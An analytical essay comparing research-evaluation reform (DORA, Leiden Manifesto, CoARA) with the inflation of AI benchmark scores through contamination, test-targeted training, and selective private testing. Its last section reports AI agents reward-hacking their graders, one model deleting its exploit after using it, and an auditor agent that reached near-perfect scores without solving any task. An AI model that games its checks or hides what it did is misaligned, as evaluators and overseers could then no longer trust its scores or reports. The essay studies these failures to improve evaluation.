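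The Leiden Manifesto recommends percentiles for comparisons between fields. Top mathematics journals have impact factors of about 3 and top cell biology journals about 30, so raw citation counts would favour biologists. A percentile indicator instead measures the share of a university's papers that are among, say, the most cited 10% in their field. It is also less sensitive to outliers. If a university has 100 papers with 10 citations each and one of them rises to 5,000, the average rises from 10 to 59.9, but the share of papers in the top 10% rises by at most one percentage point.

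Under principles 4 and 5, evaluators should keep their data and methods open, transparent and simple, and let the people they evaluate check both. After a public debate in 2010 about the technical properties of an important indicator, Leiden University's centre for science studies revised it. That debate could not have happened if the calculation had been secret. However, simplicity can conflict with the principle about fields. A percentile is harder to check than an average, which anyone can work out by hand, because it requires the citation records of an entire discipline.

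Under Principle 8 of the Leiden Manifesto, evaluators should not treat uncertain concepts as exact quantities, and should publish error bars where they can and use several indicators. Hicks and Wouters complained that the impact factor was reported to three decimal places only to avoid ties, and said one was enough. Clarivate has since switched to one decimal place.

Finally, principles 9 and 10 ask evaluators to anticipate how an indicator will change behaviour, and to review and update their indicators regularly. The example for principle 9 is Australia's payment by publication, which was worth 800 Australian dollars per refereed paper in 2000. The Australian evidence was later disputed. That weakens the example, but not the advice to expect indicators to change behaviour, since the Indonesian academics Purnell studied also produced more of what the rules counted.

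Some of these conditions cost money, and Hicks and Wouters told evaluators to budget for accurate data. The manifesto has no mechanism for making them do so. It sets no timetable and has no complaints procedure, and a university can praise all ten principles without changing how it evaluates research.

### CoARA's commitment to expert review

CoARA's founders tried to provide the missing means of putting reform into practice. According to Alberto Baccini's *CoARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation*, the European Commission began consulting on reform in March 2021. Twelve people from the Commission and Science Europe, an association of research funders, drafted the text between February and July 2022, and organisations could sign it from that September.

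Signatories of the *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022) make ten commitments, four of them "core". The first core commitment is to recognise diverse contributions and careers, including teaching, software and peer review. The second is to base assessment primarily on qualitative evaluation, centred on peer review and supported by quantitative indicators. The other two are to abandon inappropriate uses of journal and publication metrics, especially the impact factor and h-index, and to avoid using university rankings when assessing research.

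The other six commitments concern implementation. Signatories must provide resources, revise their criteria with the researchers concerned, train assessors, share experience, report progress, and evaluate the new practices with evidence. An annex suggests that organisations ask how people might game any new criterion. This is sensible, because people can also exaggerate in written accounts of their achievements.

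The word "inappropriate" leaves signatories considerable latitude. The agreement defines it to include judging research outputs by where they appeared, which resembles DORA's ban. The definition also covers relying "exclusively" on counts of papers, citations or grants. A committee that combines a citation count with a brief discussion could therefore argue that it complies, if it can also claim that peer review came first.

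The agreement asks organisations to share an action plan with milestones by the end of 2023 or within one year of signing, and to complete at least one cycle of reviewing and developing their criteria by the end of 2027 or within five years of signing. But it is not legally binding, members mainly assess their own progress, and they may leave at any time. According to CoARA, an organisation can also sign without joining the coalition, but it must still share an action plan and has no vote.

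### What promotion rules can reveal

Universities write down their promotion rules, which makes these a convenient place to look for the effects of reform. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) examined 864 documents from 129 American and Canadian universities, chosen at random within three types of institution. The researchers searched for "impact factor" and closely related terms such as "high-impact journal", but left out vaguer phrases such as "top-tier journal", which might not refer to the metric. Two researchers separately classified each mention as supportive, cautious or neutral and noted what the metric was said to measure. They agreed on 86% of the mentions, and a third researcher settled the others.

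Thirty universities, or 23%, mentioned the impact factor or a closely related metric. These included 40% of research-intensive universities, 18% of those that mainly award master's degrees, and none of those that focus on undergraduates. Twenty-six of the 30 supported using the metric in at least one document, and four expressed caution in at least one. None prohibited it. Nineteen associated it with quality, the inference that DORA's signatories reject.

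One institute at Loyola University went further and multiplied each paper's citations by the impact factor of its journal. Under this formula, a paper with 10 citations in a journal with an impact factor of 10 scores 100. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 2 needs 50 citations to get the same score. The institute said this would encourage staff to publish in the best journals.

These figures could understate the metric's influence, since a committee can favour famous journals without written instructions, and McKiernan and colleagues did not observe committees. The figures also do not show that DORA failed. The study has no baseline from before 2013, so the 23% might be a rise or a fall, and few of the American universities had promised to follow DORA. ASCB's *Evolving DORA*, by the declaration's programme director, reported about two years later that only six research organisations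 in the United States had signed, compared with 85 in the United Kingdom.

The broadest survey of promotion rules, *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025), examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 190 academic institutions and 58 government agencies in 121 countries. Lim and colleagues collected the policies between 2016 and 2023 through members and alumni of the Global Young Academy, an international society of early-career researchers. They checked each policy for 30 criteria and weighted the results by the number of researchers in each country, so that the percentages approximate what an average applicant would face.

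On this basis, 92% of policies used quantitative measures of research output and 77% used qualitative ones, so at least 69% used both. This looks closer to the mix of the two that the Leiden Manifesto recommended than to assessment by numbers alone, though a policy that mentions both may still give nearly all the weight to one.

The 92% is not the share of policies that violate DORA, whose central recommendation does not cover the two most common quantitative measures, patents (63%) and the number of publications (62%). Only 27% of policies mentioned citations, and 43% mentioned whether a recognised database indexed the journal, which was the criterion closest to the one DORA's signatories reject. Policies covering 11% of candidates explicitly warned against misusing such metrics.

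Whether a policy uses qualitative criteria seems to depend on who writes it. In the richer countries that Lim and colleagues call the Global North, 89% of institutions' own policies used such criteria, compared with 34% of national policies. A university may therefore sign a declaration in good faith and still be subject to a government formula. An annex to CoARA's agreement acknowledges that national regulations sometimes hold organisations back.

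Lim and colleagues' cross-sectional study compares different policies without following the same ones through time, so it cannot show what DORA caused. If signatories used fewer journal metrics than other universities, DORA might have changed them, or universities that already disliked journal metrics might have been the ones to sign. A government might also have changed the rules for everyone. Lim and colleagues classified policies by such things as region, income, discipline and career track, not by whether the institution had signed DORA.

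A better test would follow signatories and similar non-signatories from before 2013. If the share using impact factors fell from 40% to 25% among signatories and from 40% to 35% among non-signatories, the signatories' share would have fallen by 10 percentage points more. That difference would measure DORA's effect only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without it. The test would also cover only written policies, which might change while committees go on choosing the same people.

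### What funders and universities changed

Some changes are much easier to connect with the reforms. The European Research Council, the EU's leading funder of basic research, signed DORA in July 2021 and changed its application rules. Research Professional News reported that applicants could no longer list impact factors next to their publications. The council also invited them more explicitly to explain briefly why their work was scientifically important. A funder can change the rules for thousands of applicants at once, but a reviewer who knows the journals will still recognise their names.

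The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, requires the institutions it funds to commit publicly to judging research on its merits and to discourage inappropriate stand-ins such as the journal's title. After signing DORA in 2018, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory formed a working group to examine how it assessed students, postdoctoral fellows and faculty. In China, according to the same ASCB article, selected universities, hospitals and other institutions began testing assessment methods that put less emphasis on the impact factor.

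Publishers had easier changes to make. Cagan announced in 2013 that the Company of Biologists would show its journals' impact factors alongside other metrics, ask for statements of each author's contribution, and set no limit on references. These were real changes, but the publisher could make them without giving up its impact factors, and hiring committees could still use those impact factors.

In 2020, Yale's biophysics and biochemistry department removed names from applications for assistant professorships. It invited 14 people to interview, including seven women and seven people of colour. ASCB's article presents the outcome as a success, but without figures for earlier searches it is hard to know how much the anonymity contributed. The experiment also targeted bias among the people reading applications, which removing the impact factor does not solve.

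Elsewhere, signing DORA often led to little that outsiders could see. The organisation had asked new institutional signatories to post a public statement about their plans, but approved their signatures without one. Its staff later checked signatories' websites and found very few statements. DORA therefore made a statement compulsory for organisations signing from 1 January 2025. It encouraged existing signatories to publish one by January 2026, but did not require it.

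DORA's guidance suggests that a statement should describe the organisation's goals, its current plans and whom to contact. An organisation can satisfy this by announcing a task force, but even then its staff and applicants have a public promise to quote when a committee asks for impact factors. DORA's leaders had noticed that organisations joined similar bodies that demanded more of their members, which suggests that DORA had not needed its earlier leniency to attract signatures.

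SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on* counted 921 CoARA signatories in early 2026, 800 of them full members. CoARA's *Action Plans Analysis* explains that signatories must deposit their action plans openly. Baccini found 191 plans in the repository in April 2025, and the study that SwissCore describes drew on 263. Even 263 plans is fewer than three for every ten signatories. Recent signatories may still have had time to file, and the study may have closed before the latest plans arrived, but timing alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

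A few members have published follow-up reports. In *Follow-up Report on the CoARA Action Plan of AQU Catalunya*, Torres-Solà, Arboix Codina and Gisbert Cervera (2026) reported that Catalonia's quality agency met 86% of its objectives in the plan's first year, helped by new criteria for accrediting academic staff. ANECA (2026), Spain's national agency, has issued its third report. These reports are more informative than a signature, but an agency that chooses its own objectives and grades its own progress can score highly by choosing modest ones. *Tensions in the adoption of CoARA within the Spanish scientific system*, a 2026 conference paper based on interviews with policy makers and researchers, found that reform there does not simply replace the old evaluation.

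CoARA seems aware of the problem. CoARA (2026) noted growing demand for stronger monitoring and evaluation in connection with its September conference in Paris, where its national chapters discussed how to close the gap between commitments and practice. CoARA (2026) has scheduled a board election for 9 December, with one candidate for chair and 35 for the seven other seats. The new board will be in office when the first signatories reach their five-year mark in 2027.

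In June 2026 the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, also asked for advice on aligning its incentives with collaboration, rigour and replication. Cambridge University Press' *Supporting reform on research assessment* (2026) quotes the agency's observation that current metrics "rely heavily on individual-level indicators of productivity". The request doesn't commit the agency to any change, but a change in its grant rules could affect many universities that never signed DORA.

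Six senior microbiologists gave a gloomier account that month in Times Higher Education. Their article, *Academic renewal needs pressure from below and responsibility from above* (2026), argued that institutions had adopted the language of responsible assessment much faster than the practice. Departments could praise narrative CVs, in which candidates explain their contributions in prose, and still rank the candidates by the journals they published in. The article relied on experience and argument rather than a survey, but DORA's own check of its signatories' websites also suggests that practice has lagged.

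### A statistical defence of the impact factor

Committees may have a better reason than laziness for looking at journals. In a published debate, *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists should be based on article specific measures*, Yang defended the impact factor, arguing in part that it correlates with journals' quality and reputation. He cited a survey in which American specialists in internal medicine rated nine general medical journals. But DORA's objection is to using the metric for single articles, and a correlation between journals does not establish that it works for those.

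Ludo Waltman, a co-author of the Leiden Manifesto, and Vincent Traag addressed that objection in 2020. Their computer simulations showed that the impact factor can be a more accurate guide to an article's value than the article's own citation count under some conditions, and a less accurate one under others. Critics usually point out that a journal's average is a poor guide to the citations of any one article, as in the earlier example of ten articles and an impact factor of 10. But a committee wants to know the article's value, and its citations are only an unreliable sign of that.

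A simpler model than theirs gives the idea. Suppose that an article's citations, $c$, equal its value plus luck, and that luck averages out across a journal, so that the journal's mean, $m$, is the average value of its articles. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance of value among the journal's articles and $\sigma_l^2$ the variance of luck. Estimating an article's value by the journal's mean gives an average squared error of $\sigma_v^2$, and estimating it by the article's citations gives $\sigma_l^2$. The journal's mean is therefore better whenever its articles are of similar value and their citations depend heavily on luck. Combining the two is better still:

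$$\text{estimated value} = w\,c + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_l^2}$$

If value has a standard deviation of 5 and luck has a standard deviation of 10, then $w$ is 25/125, or 0.2. The best estimate for an article with 30 citations in a journal averaging 10 is then 14, which is closer to the journal's mean than to the article's count. Estimating this way gives an average squared error of 20, compared with 25 using the journal's mean alone and 100 using the article's citations alone. If the standard deviations are swapped, $w$ is 0.8 and the estimate is 26.

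The first defect DORA lists in the impact factor is that citations are spread unevenly across a journal's articles. Waltman and Traag are right that this does not prove statistically that the impact factor is a poor guide to individual articles, because the uneven spread could result from differences in the articles' value or from luck. But they did not show that real journals meet the conditions that favour the impact factor, which is difficult because nobody can observe an article's true value. They also thought the debate should concentrate on how using the metric affects science.

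That question weakens the defence considerably. The calculation assumes that the journal's mean reflects the value of its articles, but the International Journal of Surgery's impact factor fell from 15.3 to 6.9 when five papers were excluded. A committee that used the higher figure would overrate almost everyone else who published there. Greater reliance on journal averages also gives editors more to gain by inflating them. The defence is strongest for a new article, which has had no time to collect citations, but DORA's alternative is for the committee to read the article.

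### How reliable is expert judgement?

Reviewers who judge research by reading it also make errors. Suppose four reviewers score a grant application and their independent errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 5, so adding reviewers reduces random error. But if all four overrate applicants from famous laboratories by 8 points, their average has the same 8-point bias, and so would the average of forty such reviewers. Adding reviewers also wouldn't remove a shared preference for people they know or resemble.

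Baccini thinks CoARA's supporters have neglected reviewers' self-interest. The agreement calls peer review the most robust method known and relies on training and regular improvement to correct its biases. He replies that reviewers who compete with the people they assess may not want good work rewarded unless it is their own or their group's. He cites simulations of journal peer review in which a minority of selfish referees drastically lowered standards. The results of such simulations depend on their designers' assumptions about how selfish people behave, but he also cites studies of national assessments in Britain and Italy as evidence that panels favoured particular schools of thought.

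Metrics can protect an outsider from such a panel, because a researcher without a powerful supervisor can point to widely cited papers and make the committee explain itself. In the Netherlands, some professors have opposed a national programme to reform assessment because they fear that young scholars will suffer if universities abandon international criteria. Yet a well-connected researcher may gain from citation counts as well as from panels. Lim and colleagues observe that metrics attract evaluators partly because they seem to limit favouritism, but that citations themselves reflect social networks.

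Lack of time is a harder problem to solve. If 200 people apply for a post and each submits five papers, reading every paper for half an hour takes 500 hours, before any discussion. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* cites the open-access advocate Peter Suber, who noted that committee members cannot all be experts in a candidate's field and often have too many candidates to read each one closely. Checking the prestige of the journals is faster. ASCB's article likewise identifies the limited capacity of faculty and staff as a major barrier to reform. A committee that gives up the impact factor without gaining time may rely on its general impression of the journals instead.

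The strongest case for expert judgement is that reviewers can notice things that citation counts don't show, such as a flawed method, an important negative result or a candidate's actual share of a large collaboration. This is most valuable for a shortlist, where there are few enough candidates for reviewers to read their work properly. The case is weaker for reducing 200 applications to 20, or comparing thousands of papers across a country. The Leiden Manifesto's combination of reading and suitable indicators seems more defensible than either alone, provided that assessors have to give reasons whether they follow the numbers or depart from them.

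CoARA's agreement permits such a combination. Specialists in citation analysis have nevertheless accused the coalition of "scientometric denialism". They include Daniel Torres-Salinas, who helped plant the false citations in Google Scholar in 2012. The charge seems overstated, because the agreement explicitly allows responsible use of indicators, but it reflects a real disagreement about which part of the combination should come first.

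### Does CoARA change only the tools?

Baccini mainly objects to what he calls administrative evaluation, whether it uses metrics or expert panels. He distinguishes it from the judgements scientists make in the course of their work. Scientists judge a paper when they decide whether to build on it, and others can contest their view in public indefinitely. An administrative panel ends the argument by deciding who gets a post or a grant, using criteria that a government or institution has set. In Italy, a researcher who disagrees with the result of the national assessment has to go to court.

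Baccini argues that CoARA has replaced one way of assessing research with another without asking whether to keep assessing it. He draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that scientific priorities in a democracy should be those that an ideal, well-informed discussion among people of every viewpoint would endorse. CoARA's definitions of quality and impact did not come from such a discussion. Baccini says the European Commission and a small group of institutions determined its main features, despite a consultation that the Commission said involved more than 350 organisations. He adds that individual researchers cannot sign CoARA's agreement, whereas DORA asks them to change how they behave on committees.

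Baccini's account of CoARA is largely correct. None of the agreement's four core commitments requires a signatory to abolish an assessment. Supporters could point to a principle in the agreement that organisations should limit assessment frameworks to those that are necessary. This answers part of the charge, but under the agreement each organisation decides what is necessary.

Whether Baccini's objection is a reason to reject the agreement depends on the kind of assessment. Universities must choose between applicants and funders must choose between projects, and he accepts that these decisions will continue, under fair procedures. A better tool is an improvement there, because someone has to decide anyway. His objection is stronger against national exercises such as Britain's Research Excellence Framework and Italy's equivalent, in which panels grade large numbers of papers that journals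 have already reviewed and other scientists are already debating. A government could make those exercises smaller or less frequent, which would free some of the reviewers' time for appointments and grants.

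## How AI benchmark scores are inflated

Citations come from other researchers, so anyone who wants more of them has to persuade, pressure, pay or impersonate somebody. AI developers have much more control over their scores. They train the model, choose which version to enter and often run the test themselves, and at each step they can raise the score without making the model more useful. The studies of these methods do not compare them with citation practices, so the parallels drawn here are inferences.

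### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where people have posted the questions and answers of many benchmarks. A model trained on a question may reproduce its answer but fail a similar question. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for traces of it in the model's output.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a simple way to find such traces. The researchers showed four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, a few solved examples from a benchmark and a new question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. A base model usually continues in the same format with made-up questions. But after answering a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems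 in the test in their original order, with the official solutions and even the test's misspelling of "example".

The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the official answer, none of which had appeared in its input. By this standard, ERNIE leaked 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

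| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, with its GSM8K score dropping from 91.2% to 17.2%. The copied problems are about as direct as evidence of contamination can be, but the right-hand column applies a penalty and does not estimate what ERNIE would score without the leak. Since 80.1% of the problems had leaked, ERNIE could earn marks only on the other 19.9%, and it got about 86% of those right (17.2/19.9). If the leaked problems were about as hard as the rest, contamination added roughly 5 points to the original score, far less than the 74-point drop. It may have added more, because the matching rule misses any problem that a model has seen but does not reproduce word for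 word, and the 19.9% may include some of these.

Someone choosing between models may care more about whether contamination changes how they rank. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that it usually does not. They compared how 47 public models had answered 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, in their original wording and paraphrased. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The two versions produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

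To check that their method could detect contamination, Xiao and Cheng also applied it to small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Under the standard form of leakage, these models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after allowing for the gap in a clean model. Models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. After Xiao and Cheng added the contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, two of them fell 17 and 10 places when the questions were paraphrased.

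Contamination changes a ranking only if some models benefit much more than others. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, the order hardly changed until the favoured models had gained about 16 percentage points. But their 47 models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and contamination may be less even among the models of late 2026. ERNIE may be the kind of exception they allowed for, although it fell to last place partly under a harsh rule that gives no credit for leaked items. Even when the ranking is stable, a score of 91% can mislead a school that reads it as the chance that a model will solve its pupils' problems.

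Contamination has no close counterpart among citation practices, because citation counts don't come from a test whose answers can leak. It more closely resembles what happened in Texarkana, where contractors taught pupils the answers to the final test, though the contractors acted deliberately and an AI developer may not have.

### Training for the test

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the test but includes none of its questions. This breaks no rule and is often good engineering, since a model that will write code should be trained on coding tasks. The score becomes misleading when the model improves only on the benchmark.

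MaxxBench, a test by the researchers Lo and Lo, checks for this problem by slightly altering the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and adjusting the marking to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a rerun of the test with two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%.

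These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are an upper estimate of the inflation if the altered tasks are also harder. Xiao and Cheng found this problem in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the sensible ending for a passage. Paraphrasing the passages lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 percentage points, as much as deliberate contamination might. They could correct for this by comparing against a clean model. The MaxxBench rerun had no such baseline, so it cannot separate inflation from added difficulty.

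Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They trained three copies of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the site. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site's visitors, using another AI model to judge each copy's replies against those of a fixed opponent. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on the site's data made the model much better at the site's kind of request but no better at exam questions.

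Arena, as the site's operator is now called, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so a gain on it cannot be read as a gain on the live site. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but some benefit on the live site is plausible because visitors repeat requests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests in their December 2024 sample reappeared word for word in January.

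Developers also have unequal access to the requests that users send to Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, but its figure included models released without the data and code used to build them. Singh and colleagues' revised paper estimates that those models received another 29.7%, for an open-model total of 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

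It can be hard to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test or trained it on the test itself. Terminal-Bench gives agents (AI systems that carry out a task in several steps) tasks on a computer's command line, and checks the results with tests that the agents are not supposed to see. In a second rerun in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output appeared to include requirements found only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, up from 1 for its predecessor.

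One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included the range of each of the four voices. The hidden test checked these ranges, but the instructions did not mention them. The model may have learned them from the test, but it could also have learned them from a music textbook. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker offers stronger evidence. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the rule.

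*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes another kind of test, which compares scores across benchmarks to see whether those on one benchmark rose unusually after its release. Either leaked questions or training on similar tasks could cause such a rise, and the test does not try to distinguish between them.

The citation practice most similar to tuning a model for a coding benchmark is publishing reporting guidelines or review articles because they attract citations. The guidelines may be useful and the model may write good code, but citation counts and benchmark scores can rise faster than the quality they are supposed to measure.

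### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena avoids part of the contamination problem because a model can't have memorised a request that a visitor has not yet written. But developers could test unreleased models there under codenames, see the results privately, and release whichever version they preferred. Singh and colleagues studied how common this was and how much it helped. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

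*The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena had promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published under its former name, that anyone could audit the leaderboard from public data, but those data appeared to omit the private tests. The researchers therefore visited the site between January and March 2025, asked the anonymous models who had made them, and collected 5,864 pairs of replies. They identified 27 private models from Meta, all tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

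A model's output about its own origins is not always reliable, and some of the operator's own systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. But the total number of private models is probably too low, since it covers only the main leaderboard. The researchers found another 16 private models from Meta on the image leaderboard.

Choosing the best of several versions inflates a score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten versions with a true score of 1,200, and the votes measure each with a standard deviation of 15 points. Some versions will score above 1,200 by luck, and the developer will choose the luckiest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score among $N$ versions is

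$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] = \mu + \sigma e_N, \qquad e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\mu$ is the true score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the errors. The functions $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For ten versions, $e_N$ is about 1.54, so the best one should score about 1,223, which is 23 points too high. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a lead of 23 points corresponds to winning about 53% of contests and a lead of 100 points to winning 64%.

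More votes reduce the error. Singh and colleagues estimate the standard deviation for evenly matched models at about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. A standard deviation of 15 therefore corresponds to only about 540 votes, fewer than the site's present minimum of 1,000. The expected inflation for equally good versions is:

| Versions tested | About 540 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
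|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 23 points | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 30 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 34 points | 25 points | 14 points |

These figures are much smaller than the best-known one in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. That figure appears in the paper's summary of results, but its detailed account of the simulation reports a gain of about 50 points from twenty versions. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require the scores to have a standard deviation of 65, and a gain of 50 points from twenty would require one of 27. Random error is smaller than that when there are thousands of votes.

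The paper's figure is larger mainly because its simulated versions really do differ in quality. The variance of the observed scores is then the sum of the variance in quality and the variance of the errors:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

As an illustration, Singh and colleagues use a standard deviation of 20 points for quality. If 3,000 votes add an error of 6.3 points, the combined standard deviation is 21, and the best of ten versions should score 32 points above their average. In the paper's appendix, the researchers also replace $e_N$ with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is too high for these numbers of versions. For 50 versions, it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25.

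Arena replied that the variance in the simulation was "arbitrarily chosen" and that the numbers had nothing to do with its site. Arena's own simulation found an effect of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table. Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 17.7 for identical versions. The two sides' estimates of how much luck contributes are therefore fairly close.

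*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note making the same case as Arena, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. It argues that helping developers find the best version is part of a benchmark's job. The note is right about the statistics. In the example with ten unequal versions, quality accounts for 20²/(20² + 6.3²), or 91%, of the variance. The same weighting of value against luck applied to journal articles and their citations. About 29 of the 32 points therefore reflect real differences in quality, and fresh votes would remove only the other three.

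But the 29 points reflect a gain in appeal to Chatbot Arena's visitors. A developer who tests ten versions on them will tend to find the one that suits their tastes, while a rival who enters only one can't choose. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one this way. Arena answered that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. According to The Decoder, Arena also said it was "a positive thing" if such tests help developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences. Large companies still benefit more from this rule because they have more versions to enter.

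Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, and Arena pointed out that they overlapped. If these are 95% margins, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore unsurprising, but a developer who can discard the lower score still gains four places.

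The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. This gap is harder to explain by chance, and it shows how much a developer could gain by choosing between two versions that performed about equally in its own tests.

### Llama 4 and the present rules

Choosing a version by its votes is less troubling if users then get that version. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena in early April 2025, but the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Users were puzzled because they did not find the model better than those ranked below it.

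The operator published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to add the public version and tighten its rules. The customised model may well have earned its votes honestly, but readers were misled because they took its rank as information about the public version.

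The episode is evidence of substitution, and the count of 27 private models is evidence that Meta could disclose results selectively. Together they make it likely that Meta used the site to guide its choice of model. The other private models' scores are unknown because neither Meta nor the operator had to publish them, so outsiders cannot calculate how many points Meta gained.

Arena last updated its rules on 30 April 2026. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before it has a stable rating. Once a tested model is public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard before the general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Testing of a public model cannot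 be stopped once it has started, and Arena publishes the score at the end.

The rule about fresh votes reduces the effect of luck, and the rule about identical models is meant to prevent a repeat of Llama 4. If Arena pooled 3,000 votes from a private test with 3,000 fresh ones, for example, an inflation of 14 points would fall to 7 and keep falling as votes came in. But developers are still allowed to test many versions on the site's visitors and leave the failures unpublished, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score belongs to a developer's only attempt or its thirtieth. Arena is now more open about the practice, and tells visitors that the codenamed models they meet are unreleased versions from developers looking for the best one.

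Selective disclosure has no close counterpart in citation counting. A journal cannot publish ten versions of an issue, wait two years and keep only the one that drew the most citations. A researcher can leave weak papers off a CV, but they remain in the databases, and omitting them does not raise an h-index. The Llama 4 substitution has no counterpart either, since a committee can normally read the same paper that people cite.

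### Earning marks without doing the task

A benchmark for agents needs software to check and score their work. Sometimes an agent passes the checks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. In about a quarter of the answers marked correct, the model had copied the official repair. Marking those answers wrong would lower its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of them without copying.

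AI agents can exploit flaws in a test to raise their scores without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in more than 30% of evaluation runs. They also mention a case documented by Anthropic in which a later model deleted its exploit after using it. Developers train such systems by rewarding high scores, and a shortcut earns the same reward as doing the task.

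In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing and desktop computer use. They built an automated auditor from a coding agent and instructed it to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The auditor had to follow each benchmark's official procedure and could use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

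The auditor achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, without solving a single task. AgentBench was somewhat harder to exploit because its tasks are so varied. The auditor also reported 219 flaws, but this total is less informative than it sounds because it counts minor faults in one task alongside faults that exposed an entire benchmark. The worst flaws usually arose because the agent was poorly separated from the marking software, or because that software relied on results the agent could alter.

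Wang and colleagues' audit shows how high an agent could score by deliberately cheating. It does not show that published scores on these benchmarks are false, since an ordinary agent may attempt the tasks honestly even where it could cheat. But a score of 90% on a benchmark where cheating can produce nearly 100% is weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks what the agent did.

The researchers then had another agent repair the benchmarks. Its repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but the auditor then found new ones. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks had basic design flaws that small repairs could not fix.

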